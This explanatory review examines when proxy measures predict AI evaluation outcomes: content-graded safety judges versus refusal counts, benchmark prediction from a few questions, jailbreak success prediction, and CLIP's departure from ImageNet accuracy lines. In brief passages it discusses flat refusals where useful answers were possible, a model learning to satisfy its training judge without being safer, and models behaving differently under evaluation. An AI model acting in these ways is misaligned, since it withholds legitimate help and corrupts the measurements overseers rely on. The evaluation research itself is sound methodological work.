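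Yuan and colleagues tested the new training by building two models with the same architecture, data and general training recipe, changing only the safety training. They graded both models for safety and helpfulness on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT use. On openly malicious prompts, the two models were about equally safe, but the new model's safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale where a flat refusal scores 1. The new model must have replaced many flat refusals with more useful answers, so counting refusals would have shown a large difference between two models of similar safety.

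A judge that grades content instead of counting refusals avoids this problem only if its standard for harmful content matches the developer's. OpenAI changed its standard at the same time. Its old policy on illegal activity ruled out anything close to advice or instructions, while the new one depends on whether an answer would make the harmful act materially easier. The new policy allows a broad overview of common car-theft methods, but a judge with a stricter standard may count such an answer as partial compliance, which both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* treat as harmful.

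A yes-or-no verdict also hides differences in severity. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's. These two models differ in much more than their safety training, but the matched pair showed a similar shift towards milder failures. Two models with the same attack success rate could therefore pose different risks.

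OpenAI's own figures depend on automated judges too. One judge rewarded answers during training for following the content policy, and another graded answers by the same policy during testing. A model trained this way could learn to score well with the judge without giving safer answers, and a similar judge might not detect this. Yuan and colleagues partly checked for this by asking outside reviewers, who did not see the policy, to rate answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. The reviewers rated 90 per cent of the new model's answers as safe and 87 per cent of the matched refusal model's, so the automated graders had not missed an obvious decline in safety. But the reviewers, recruited for their record on general knowledge work, may not have been able to spot a dangerous detail in a specialised answer.

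## Estimating a new model's scores from earlier models' results

Running a full benchmark on every new model takes a lot of computation. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites 4,200 hours of processor time for one large model on HELM, a collection of language-model tests. Benchmark prediction avoids most of this computation by running the new model on a few of the questions and inferring its full score from how earlier models did on all of them. The result on the few questions is the proxy, and the full score is the target measure.

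Predicting a full benchmark score from a short test should be easier than predicting the results of a red-teaming campaign from plain requests, because the short and full tests contain the same kind of question. If the prediction is wrong, either the sample of questions was unlucky or the new model doesn't behave like the source models. Benchmark prediction is therefore a good way to study population validity, and researchers already have results from hundreds of models.

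### How earlier models help

The simplest method does not use earlier models' results. The evaluator asks the new model n randomly chosen questions and reports the share p that it gets right, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that gets 70 per cent right, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points with 50 questions and 3.2 with 200.

Regression improves the estimate by using the source models. The evaluator already has each source model's full score and its answers to the same 50 questions. The regression finds a weight for each question so that the weighted answers predict the full score, and the evaluator then applies those weights to the new model's answers. There are often few source models relative to the number of questions, so Zhang and colleagues use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

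Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead models each answer. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The source models' answers determine a and b for every question. The new model's few answers determine its θ, and the formula then estimates how it would do on the rest.

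Other methods select questions carefully, for example by grouping questions that the source models answered alike and asking one from each group. This seems to help only modestly. When Zhang and colleagues searched 10,000 random sets of 50 questions for the best one, the average error of the regression fell only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) reports similar results for TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Across samples of 2 to 50 per cent of the questions, the plain average of a random sample had a mean error of 3.9 points. Two established selection methods had errors of 3.3 and 5.0, and the paper's own method had 2.9.

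### When the new models are stronger

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from at least 84 models on each (the appendix lists 83 for some). Each new model answered 50 questions. In the interpolation test, they chose three-quarters of the models at random as source models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the extrapolation test, the source models were the weakest half and the new models were the strongest 30 per cent, which is closer to the situation of a developer whose new model is better than any before it. They repeated each test 100 times.

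The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

| Method | Interpolation, 50 questions | Extrapolation, 50 questions | Extrapolation, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Weighted average of grouped questions | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
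| Item response theory with grouped questions | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In interpolation, simple regression reduced the error by an average of 37 per cent compared with the plain average. In extrapolation, its error was about three times the plain average's. Regression with the best-chosen questions performed best in interpolation but did worse than the plain average on all 19 benchmarks in extrapolation. Only augmented inverse propensity weighting still beat the plain average overall in extrapolation.

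Going from 50 questions to 200 more than halved the plain average's error but reduced the regression's only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. Error from an unlucky choice of questions would shrink with a larger sample, so most of the remaining error must come from applying the source models' pattern to models that don't follow it.

One likely cause is that a regression gives zero weight to any question that every source model got wrong, because such a question doesn't help explain why some source models scored higher than others. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and no source model answered 400 of them correctly. A new model that answers all 1,000 correctly will get every question in the sample right, but the regression will predict a score of about 60 per cent because it counts only the questions that some source model answered correctly. A larger sample won't raise the prediction, because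 the other questions will still have zero weight.

An evaluator who validated the regression on a random split would have seen none of this, because the split would have put some of the strongest models among the source models. The average error of 2.9 points would have been an accurate estimate of the error on new models similar to the source models.

### Similarity to the source models

Strength is one way in which a new model can differ from earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each new model's right and wrong answers matched those of the source models, after allowing for the agreement that their overall scores would produce by chance:

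similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

If two models each get 80 per cent of questions right independently, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A new model's similarity is the average of its similarities to all the source models.

For nearly every method except the plain average, prediction errors were larger for models that were less similar to the source models. For simple regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues call the relation strong, but a correlation of −0.2 explains only 4 per cent of the variation in error, so on some benchmarks similarity may be of little use for predicting the error for any one model. Calculating similarity also uses the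 new model's answers to the whole benchmark. An evaluator who had those answers would not need to predict the score, and 50 answers would give only a rough estimate of similarity.

### Correcting the prediction with the model's own answers

Augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW, comes from statistical work on missing data. Here the missing data are the new model's answers to the questions nobody asked it. The method fits a separate regression for each new model, which predicts how that model will do on a question from how the source models did on it. It then uses these predictions only to adjust the plain average:

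estimate = average on the questions asked + share of questions not asked × (average prediction for the questions not asked − average prediction for the questions asked).

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a new model gets 35 of a random 50 right, or 70 per cent. Predictions for this model average 61 per cent on those 50 questions and 55 per cent on the other 950. Going by these predictions, the sample was 6 points easier than the rest, so the estimate for the full benchmark is 70 + 0.95 × (55 − 61), or 64.3 per cent.

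The predictions in this example are too low, averaging 61 per cent on the sample when the model got 70 per cent right, but this does not affect the estimate. If every prediction were 9 points higher, the averages would be 70 per cent for the sample and 64 per cent for the other 950 questions, and the estimate would still be 64.3 per cent. By contrast, an evaluator who simply used the predictions for the 950 missing answers would get 55.8 per cent, because nothing would correct for the low predictions.

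Predictions can also be wrong by different amounts on different questions. These errors don't cancel in a single sample, but they tend to even out as the sample grows because the evaluator chose the questions at random. If the evaluator hand-picked the most informative questions instead, the errors might not even out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a method similar to AIPW that multiplies the predictions by an adjustable factor λ. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even when the predictions are biased. When λ is zero, the estimate is the plain average, so a well-chosen λ should never do worse than that.

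How much AIPW helps depends on how well the predictions correlate with the model's actual answers. With a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate falls by a share of up to about ρ² on a large benchmark. A correlation of 0.7 would therefore reduce the typical error by up to about 29 per cent, and a correlation of 0.5 by up to about 13 per cent. Zhang and colleagues measured similar gains of 30.4 per cent in interpolation and 12.6 per cent in extrapolation, where AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Earlier models evidently become less useful for predicting a stronger model's answers, but AIPW then loses some of its advantage rather than becoming badly wrong.

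A gain of 12.6 per cent is small, since the plain average would match it with about 65 questions instead of 50. With 200 questions, the gain in extrapolation was only 2.3 per cent. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise warns that corrections of this kind often help little in practice, and that poor predictions can make the estimate worse.

Zhang and colleagues also say that the plain average beats every other method, even in interpolation, when it uses twice as many questions. Their average results don't support this for regression, which had an error of 2.9 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 for the plain average with 100. But asking more questions is still sound advice for new models unlike the source models. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images did better on average than the plain average with 100, but worse on the models least similar to the source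 models.

The AIPW correction ensures only that the estimate of the full benchmark score is sound. If the benchmark is a poor guide to what an attacker could do, an accurate estimate of its score will still be misleading. An evaluator could apply the same correction to attack success rates by running the full attack on a random sample of requests.

### A new developer or a new level of ability

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) repeated the extrapolation test with newer methods and added a test on unfamiliar model families. Their preferred method selects questions that are informative about the full score but don't duplicate one another, then fits a regression that also uses pairs of answers. They used seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard of 448 models, with 30 source models and a tenth of the questions.

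The family test removed all the models of one family (Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta Llama or 01.AI) from the source models and predicted the removed models' scores. It used six of the seven benchmarks. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Method | Random split | Held-out family | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on selected questions | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Item response theory with grouped questions | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
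| Plain average of a random sample | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The results for stronger models agree with those of Zhang and colleagues. AIPW did best and the plain average came second, though the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. The preferred regression went from the lowest error of the four methods to the highest. Its error was still 7.6 points when the source models came from the entire bottom 70 per cent, including some only slightly weaker than the new models.

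The regression also ranked new models less accurately when they were stronger than the source models. It put 24 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, up from about 8 per cent on a random split. The plain average got 12 per cent of pairs wrong in both cases.

Holding out a family made hardly any difference, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a proxy on another company's model, but there are two reasons for caution. The source models still covered the full range of scores, so no held-out family scored far outside that range. The families also appear to be named after the organisations that published the models. If so, models that others built on Llama may have stayed among the source models when Meta's own were held out.

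Bowyer and colleagues recommend their method for models like those already tested, such as successive checkpoints of a training run, and warn against using it on models much better or worse than the tested ones. The method selects mostly medium-difficulty questions, so a much stronger model may get all of them right.

### Safety benchmarks

Researchers have recently applied item response theory to safety testing, where a high score usually means that a model refused what it should have. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted item response models to several safety benchmarks and found that the estimated abilities ranked the tested models almost exactly as their ordinary scores did (Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 1.00).

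The paper also reports that the method separates models whose ordinary scores are nearly the same. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Some of this separation comes from the change of scale. A model that scores 0.957 gives unsafe answers 43 times as often as one that scores 0.999, and converting the two scores to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), already puts them 3.8 units apart, compared with nearly five for the estimated abilities. The safest models' estimates also depend on very few unsafe answers, so the method doesn't remove the floor effect that makes plain prompting unreliable for robust models.

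All these methods assume that the same questions are hard for the new model as for the source models. New safety training could easily change this. If earlier models usually refused crude requests but complied with elaborate role-play prompts, the fitted difficulties would rank the role-play prompts as harder to refuse. A developer might then train a new model specifically to refuse role-play prompts. Its refusals of a few such prompts would make it look very safe overall, even on kinds of request that the training didn't cover.

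The fitted model can give some warning of this, because it predicts which questions a model of a given ability should pass and fail. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. It uses departures from the expected pattern to detect when a model behaves differently under evaluation, or when a company has changed the model behind its service. The same method might detect a new kind of safety training, if the evaluator asks enough questions to see a pattern.

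### Predicting jailbreak success from similar answers

The jailbreak study by Helm and colleagues, which made predictions for 79 of its 82 models, compares what models write instead of which questions they get right. The evaluator sends the same few prompts to the new model and to all the earlier ones. A text-embedding program turns each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar content have similar vectors. The distance between two models is

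D = √((1/m) Σ‖x_j − y_j‖²),

where m is the number of prompts and x_j and y_j are the two models' vectors for prompt j. A technique called multidimensional scaling then places every model in an eight-dimensional space so that the distances between points match these distances as closely as possible. The method predicts the new model's attack success rate from its position and from the positions and known rates of the earlier models.

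Helm and colleagues combined this prediction with the new model's own success rate on the few prompts, choosing the weights by cross-validation on the earlier models. The average weight on the new model's own success rate was 17 per cent with one prompt and 84 per cent with 50.

Combining similarity with the new model's own rate helped most when there were few prompts. Compared with using the model's own rate alone, it reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points with 5 prompts, 2.4 with 10 and 0.3 with 50. For identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, similarity alone had an average precision of 0.67 with 5 prompts, compared with 0.59 for the model's own rate. The combination reached 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, although similarity contributed very little with 50.

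A simpler guess, which needs no prompts, is the average success rate of earlier models from the same provider, or of all earlier models if the provider has none. The combination beat this guess with 5 prompts, whether a keyword judge or a language model scored the answers, so the answers add information beyond the provider's name. A simple form of item response theory also did well, beating similarity alone with 10 or more prompts. Adding similarity and the model's own rate to it gave the lowest errors of the methods that use prompts. With 5 prompts, the average error was 12.5 points for item response theory alone and 10.8 for all three together.

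The method also worked, though less precisely, on 100 versions of one small Gemma model that differed only in their system prompts. The versions' attack success rates ranged from 22 to 80 per cent, and the method's average precision was 0.62 with 5 prompts, 0.73 with 10 and 0.86 with 50.

### What random splits leave untested

The 200 random splits in the jailbreak study test how well the method predicts results for new models from the same population as those used to fit it. If a provider has five of the 79 models and one of them is in the test group, the chance that at least one of the other four is among the 50 models used for fitting is about 98.6 per cent.

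Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, gave a closely related method a harder test on ordinary benchmarks, holding out every model of one family at a time. The table gives average errors in percentage points for two of their four tasks.

| Questions asked | Legal reasoning, plain average | Legal reasoning, similarity | Mathematics, plain average | Mathematics, similarity |
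|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.6 | 6.8 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 7.0 |

With four questions, similarity was much better than the plain average on both tasks, so similarity doesn't depend entirely on having seen models from the same family. In mathematics, the plain average was about as good as similarity with 16 questions and much better with 64. As with the regressions on stronger models, asking more questions removed most of the plain average's error but much less of similarity's.

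Helm, Johnson and Priebe also prove that a version of their method, which gives the new model the score of its nearest neighbour, will beat the plain average if there are enough earlier models. The proof assumes that models with similar answers have similar scores, and that the population includes models close to any new one. A new kind of training could break either assumption. Two models might refuse the same few prompts in much the same words, although only one of them withstands a determined attack. Or the new model might have no close neighbours, and the method would still give it the score of the nearest one.

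The second problem may already affect the safest models. When Helm and colleagues clustered 82 models by their answers, 67 fell into one group. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-5 and Inflection 3 Productivity formed an outlying group with unusually low attack success rates and distinctive refusals. A developer with an unusually robust model would have few comparable models to base estimates on, and an average error across all 79 models wouldn't show how accurate the method is for such a model.

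Helm, Johnson and Priebe acknowledge that a nearest-neighbour prediction can't exceed the best earlier model's score, but argue that this matters little in practice because most people are testing ordinary models or checking that a small change did no damage. Their argument is reasonable for those uses, but it doesn't cover a developer testing a model with a new defence.

Neither study held out a training method, and the 82 models in the jailbreak study include no models trained with circuit breakers. A direct test would fit the predictor on models with ordinary refusal training and then apply it to models with a different defence.

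Until someone runs that test, the weights give an idea of the risk. Suppose similarity underestimates a new model's attack success rate by 30 points. With the average weights, this would lower the combined estimate by about 25 points with one prompt and about 5 points with 50. Even 5 points is far more than the 0.3 points by which similarity improved the average prediction, so an evaluator who can run 50 prompts on an unfamiliar kind of model would do better to rely on the model's own answers.

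## ImageNet accuracy as a predictor, before and after CLIP

A proxy can also fail by underestimating a model's performance, even without any attack or defence. Until 2021, a model's accuracy on ImageNet predicted its accuracy on other kinds of picture very well. Then OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, which did far better on those other pictures than its ImageNet accuracy implied. Unlike the new models that made benchmark prediction less accurate, CLIP was no more accurate on ImageNet than the source models. Researchers have studied the causes of this failure unusually thoroughly.

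### The accuracy line

In the standard ImageNet test, a model sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The photographs come from the same collection as the training images, so the test doesn't directly measure how well the model would classify pictures gathered in another way. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models on several sets of such pictures. One set was ImageNetV2, a collection of new photographs that researchers had gathered by closely following the original procedure.

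All 78 models with ordinary training did worse on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, but ImageNet accuracy predicted the new score almost perfectly, with an r² that rounds to 1.00. On ObjectNet, which shows objects against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints, r² was 0.95. The relation is a straight line when both accuracies are converted to log-odds, written here as logit:

logit(shifted accuracy) = w · logit(ImageNet accuracy) + b.

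Taori and colleagues define a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the shifted test minus the accuracy the line predicts. One ResNet-101, a standard network of the time, scored 76.2 per cent on ImageNet and came within 0.1 points of its predicted score on ImageNetV2. Another 86 models were trained or designed to be more robust, but on newly collected photographs these methods gave little or no benefit beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicted.

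In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar lines in other kinds of data. R² was 0.996 across 219 ImageNet models and 0.984 across 162 models that classified satellite images. Simple methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks. Training a model for longer, or on more images of the same kind, moved it along the line.

Accuracy on familiar data did not always predict accuracy on new data. In a tumour-detection task, models with 95 per cent accuracy on tissue samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent on samples from a new one. Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the relation, to an R² of 0.44.

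Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why lines appear. Suppose a model must separate two clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before it),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and has much the same effect as the log-odds. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy falls to about 82 per cent, and one with 95 per cent falls to about 88. The random movement hardly matters, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction a classifier already uses.

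This argument requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. Training on other data can break that condition, because the data may contain information about the shift. A red-teamer can also break it by choosing the shift after studying the model. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a similar linear relationship between results under plain prompting and results under adaptive attacks.

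### CLIP's departure from the line

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text, teaching it to pick out each image's text from 32,768 snippets. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared its best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

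| Test | What it contains | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The standard test photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | Objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
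| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

On ImageNetV2, the old line predicts about 64.2 per cent for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. CLIP scored 70.1 per cent, almost 6 points higher. On the old line, that score corresponds to about 81 per cent on ImageNet.

For sketches, ObjectNet and renditions, the ResNet-101's score is a reasonable stand-in for the line's prediction. By that estimate, the prediction was 35 to 51 points too low. The gap on ImageNet-A is the largest but the least informative, because that test includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and a ResNet-101 is similar enough to make many of the same mistakes.

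Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues had found that training on larger and more varied data was the only method that improved robustness to several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were at most about 2 points, but one such model beat its predicted score on ImageNet-R by 29.1 points. The effect was also inconsistent, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored slightly below its prediction on ImageNetV2. An evaluator in 2020 could have known that a change in training data was most likely to break the proxy, but not how large the error would be.

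CLIP's robustness had limits too. It scored only 88 per cent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where a very simple classifier using the raw pixels did better. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. An evaluator who replaced the old line with the belief that CLIP did well on every unfamiliar image would have overestimated its accuracy on MNIST.

Underestimating a model's accuracy on sketches does little harm, but an equally large underestimate of a dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws in software, would make the model look safer than it is.

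### What training on ImageNet did to the advantage

In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI suggested that ordinary models "cheat" on benchmarks by training only for them. To test this, Radford and colleagues kept CLIP's internal features fixed and trained a simple classifier on them using ImageNet's labelled training images.

Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 per cent, while average accuracy on seven tests of distribution shift fell slightly. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, the test most like ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 2.8 on sketches. Radford and colleagues concluded that the gain in effective robustness had almost entirely disappeared.

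On ImageNetV2, the adapted model was back on the old line. It scored 75.9 per cent, and the line predicts a little under 76 for a model with 85.4 per cent on ImageNet. The model could still recognise unusual pictures, scoring about 84 per cent on ImageNet-R. Most of the loss in effective robustness came from the higher ImageNet score, which raised the predicted scores without a matching rise in the actual scores.

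This experiment left CLIP's own weights unchanged. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) also fine-tuned whole CLIP-type models, which they had first trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They compared every model with a single line fitted to models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture. Across four shifted tests, LAION models averaged 6.0 points above this line and ImageNet models 5.1 points below it. Ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet removed about two-thirds of this difference, lowering the LAION models' average to 1.3 points below the line.

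The fine-tuning method also mattered. WiSE-FT, which combines a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, left the LAION models 8.3 points above the line. An evaluator who knew only that a model was fine-tuned on ImageNet couldn't have known whether the old line would apply.

### Which part of CLIP's training mattered

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. It was trained on more images from more varied sources, and it learned from captions instead of class labels. Its contrastive training objective rewarded the model for matching each image to its own text and not to others. People also used it without training it on ImageNet. Any of these differences could have explained the gap.

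Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated the explanations by changing one factor at a time. The number of images was already an unlikely cause, because in earlier experiments training on random subsets of ImageNet had lowered accuracy without moving models off the line.

To test the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one model on the images with this text, as CLIP is trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The relationship between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted test sets was roughly the same for both kinds of training, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not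 effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted test sets beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

They then removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training did improve robustness. One model first learned from the images alone, then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 11 per cent of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class.

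| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class labels | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second model's effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, so this robustness did not require full captions or zero-shot prompts. Over a hundred variations in the prompts did not explain it either, and models trained on ImageNet with other contrastive objectives showed little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause.

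The remaining difference is that CLIP had not trained on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues found that not training on the benchmark can matter even for models trained without captions. When they tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers, without further training, on CIFAR-10 and a newer version of it, the results fell on a different line from those of models trained on CIFAR-10. This is compatible with the conclusion about data, because fitting a model to a benchmark also changes the data it has learned from.

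The experiments are convincing about the models tested, but the effect they explain is much smaller than the one in OpenAI's comparison. In Shi and colleagues' tests, YFCC models were only about 4 points more robust on average than ImageNet models, measured against a common line. OpenAI's training data were private, so Fang and colleagues could not repeat the experiment on them. The same cause could plausibly explain OpenAI's gaps of 35 to 51 points, but this is an inference from smaller models to a larger one.

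### Adding a second reference test

If training data determine which line a model follows, ImageNet accuracy may be an unfair reference for models that never trained on ImageNet. Shi and colleagues showed this by building a second test from held-out YFCC images. With ImageNet as the reference, YFCC models generally looked more robust than ImageNet models on ImageNetV2. With the YFCC test as the reference, ImageNet models mostly looked more robust. In each case, the models that had not trained for the reference test scored lower on it, which lowered the accuracy predicted for them and made them look more robust.

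Their solution was to predict from both tests at once:

logit(shifted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(A₁) + w₂ · logit(A₂) + b,

where A₁ and A₂ are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests. The line becomes a plane. The table gives the fit for 107 models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture, with average errors in percentage points.

| Shifted test | R², ImageNet only | R², both tests | Error, ImageNet only | Error, both tests |
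|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 2.88 | 2.38 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 7.90 | 2.10 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.23 | 1.32 |

Adding a second predictor never worsens the fit on the source models, so new models provide a better check. For CLIP models that others had trained on LAION, which were not used in the fitting, the second predictor cut the average error across the four tests from 22.6 to 2.6 points. On ImageNet-R, the error fell from 39.8 to 7.5 points, which is still large. The second predictor hardly helped for fully fine-tuned models.

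Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than ordinary classifiers once both reference scores are taken into account. Like Fang and colleagues, they attribute CLIP's apparent advantage to training data, and the two papers differ mainly over whether to call that advantage robustness. Anyone who relied on ImageNet accuracy alone would have made the same error under either description.

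The method also requires the evaluator to know what each model trained on, have a matching reference test for each source, and fit the plane to models trained on both sources. It therefore could not have predicted the first CLIP model's results from ImageNet models alone, and it doesn't directly apply to models with private training data.

### Newer models and language models

Researchers have since described worse failures than a shift from one line to another. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make accuracy on familiar data negatively correlated with accuracy on new data. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies models trained on tables converted into text embeddings, warns that uncurated embeddings can make predictions of performance under distribution shift spurious.

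Predicting accuracy on new, unlabelled images also remains difficult. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on evidence from the model being evaluated, whose predictions may be biased after a distribution shift. It proposes adding evidence from a separate, broadly trained model.

There is some older evidence of similar regularities in language models. Miller and colleagues cite near-perfect linear relations between scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and scores on newly collected versions of it. But current language models are trained on such broad text that it is hard to tell which tests differ from their training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goal or the form of interaction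 changes. Such a benchmark would overestimate the model's robustness, whereas ImageNet accuracy underestimated CLIP's.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) studies the narrower question of whether an evaluator can predict which of a model's answers are correct. Confidence scores became much less informative when the inputs changed. A method based on the model's internal causal variables did best on eight of ten tasks with changed inputs. Because these predictions are about individual answers from one model, they don't show whether a line fitted across language models would still hold if the training data changed.

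## Checks before trusting a proxy on a new kind of model

Before CLIP appeared, an image model trained on larger and more varied data had already beaten the ImageNet line's prediction by 29 points on one test. An error that large on one model adds only 0.14 points to the average error across the 204 models in that study. Putting such models in a separate group and predicting their scores from the rest would have made the error much easier to notice.

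### Hold out whole training methods

The same exercise works for a jailbreak proxy, often with existing results. The evaluator groups the source models by training method, fits the relation between proxy and target on all but one method, and predicts the target for the method left out. Repeating this for each method gives one error per method. Che and colleagues did this with eight unlearning methods but summarized the results as a correlation, which doesn't show whether the predictions for any one method were far off.

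Suppose the predictions for six methods miss by 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 25 points. The average error is 7 points, but five of the errors are smaller than that and the sixth is much larger. The evaluator should also report the largest underestimate of the attack success rate, because underestimates make a vulnerable model look safe.

The fewer methods a proxy has been tested on, the more likely a new method is to produce a larger error than any seen so far. If the new method came from the same pool as k earlier ones, the chance of this would be about 1/(k + 1), which is 11 per cent with eight methods and 5 per cent with 19. These figures are optimistic, because developers don't pick new defences at random but design them to do something the earlier ones did not.

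Average error can also stay the same while results become less dependable. Holding out whole model families hardly changed the root-mean-square error of Bowyer and colleagues' preferred regression, but the 95 per cent margin around that error grew from about 0.05 to 0.18 points. Some of the increase is probably due to smaller test groups, since each contained a single family.

This check needs no new runs if the source models already include several defences. Otherwise, someone has to train and test more models. Testing may take much longer than training. Adding circuit breakers to Llama 3 8B took 20 minutes on one processor, but running the six-attack campaign of Beyer and colleagues on the resulting model would take another 144 hours.

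The check also depends on how the evaluator groups the models. Grafting gave very different results on two circuit-broken models, so a proxy that did well on one held-out version of a defence might fail on another.

### Compare the new model with the source models

An evaluator can list the range of proxy scores, target results, sizes and training methods among the source models, and see where the new model falls outside it. A developer can do this in minutes, but outsiders may not be able to. König and colleagues point out that companies often keep even a model's size secret, and that those that release a model's weights commonly don't disclose its training data.

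Scores are the easiest thing to compare between the new models and the source models. Bowyer and colleagues found that their regression tended to overestimate the scores of the weakest models and underestimate those of the strongest, because it pulled predictions towards the middle. That may be one reason it did badly when all the new models were stronger than the source models.

The usual margin of error gives little warning of this. For a straight line fitted to n models, the standard error of a new prediction is

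s · √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where s is the scatter around the line, x is the new model's proxy score, and x̄ is the average score of the source models. With 30 source models, a new model three standard deviations from the average gets a margin only 14 per cent wider than one at the average. The formula assumes that the line continues, and the evaluator has no evidence that it does.

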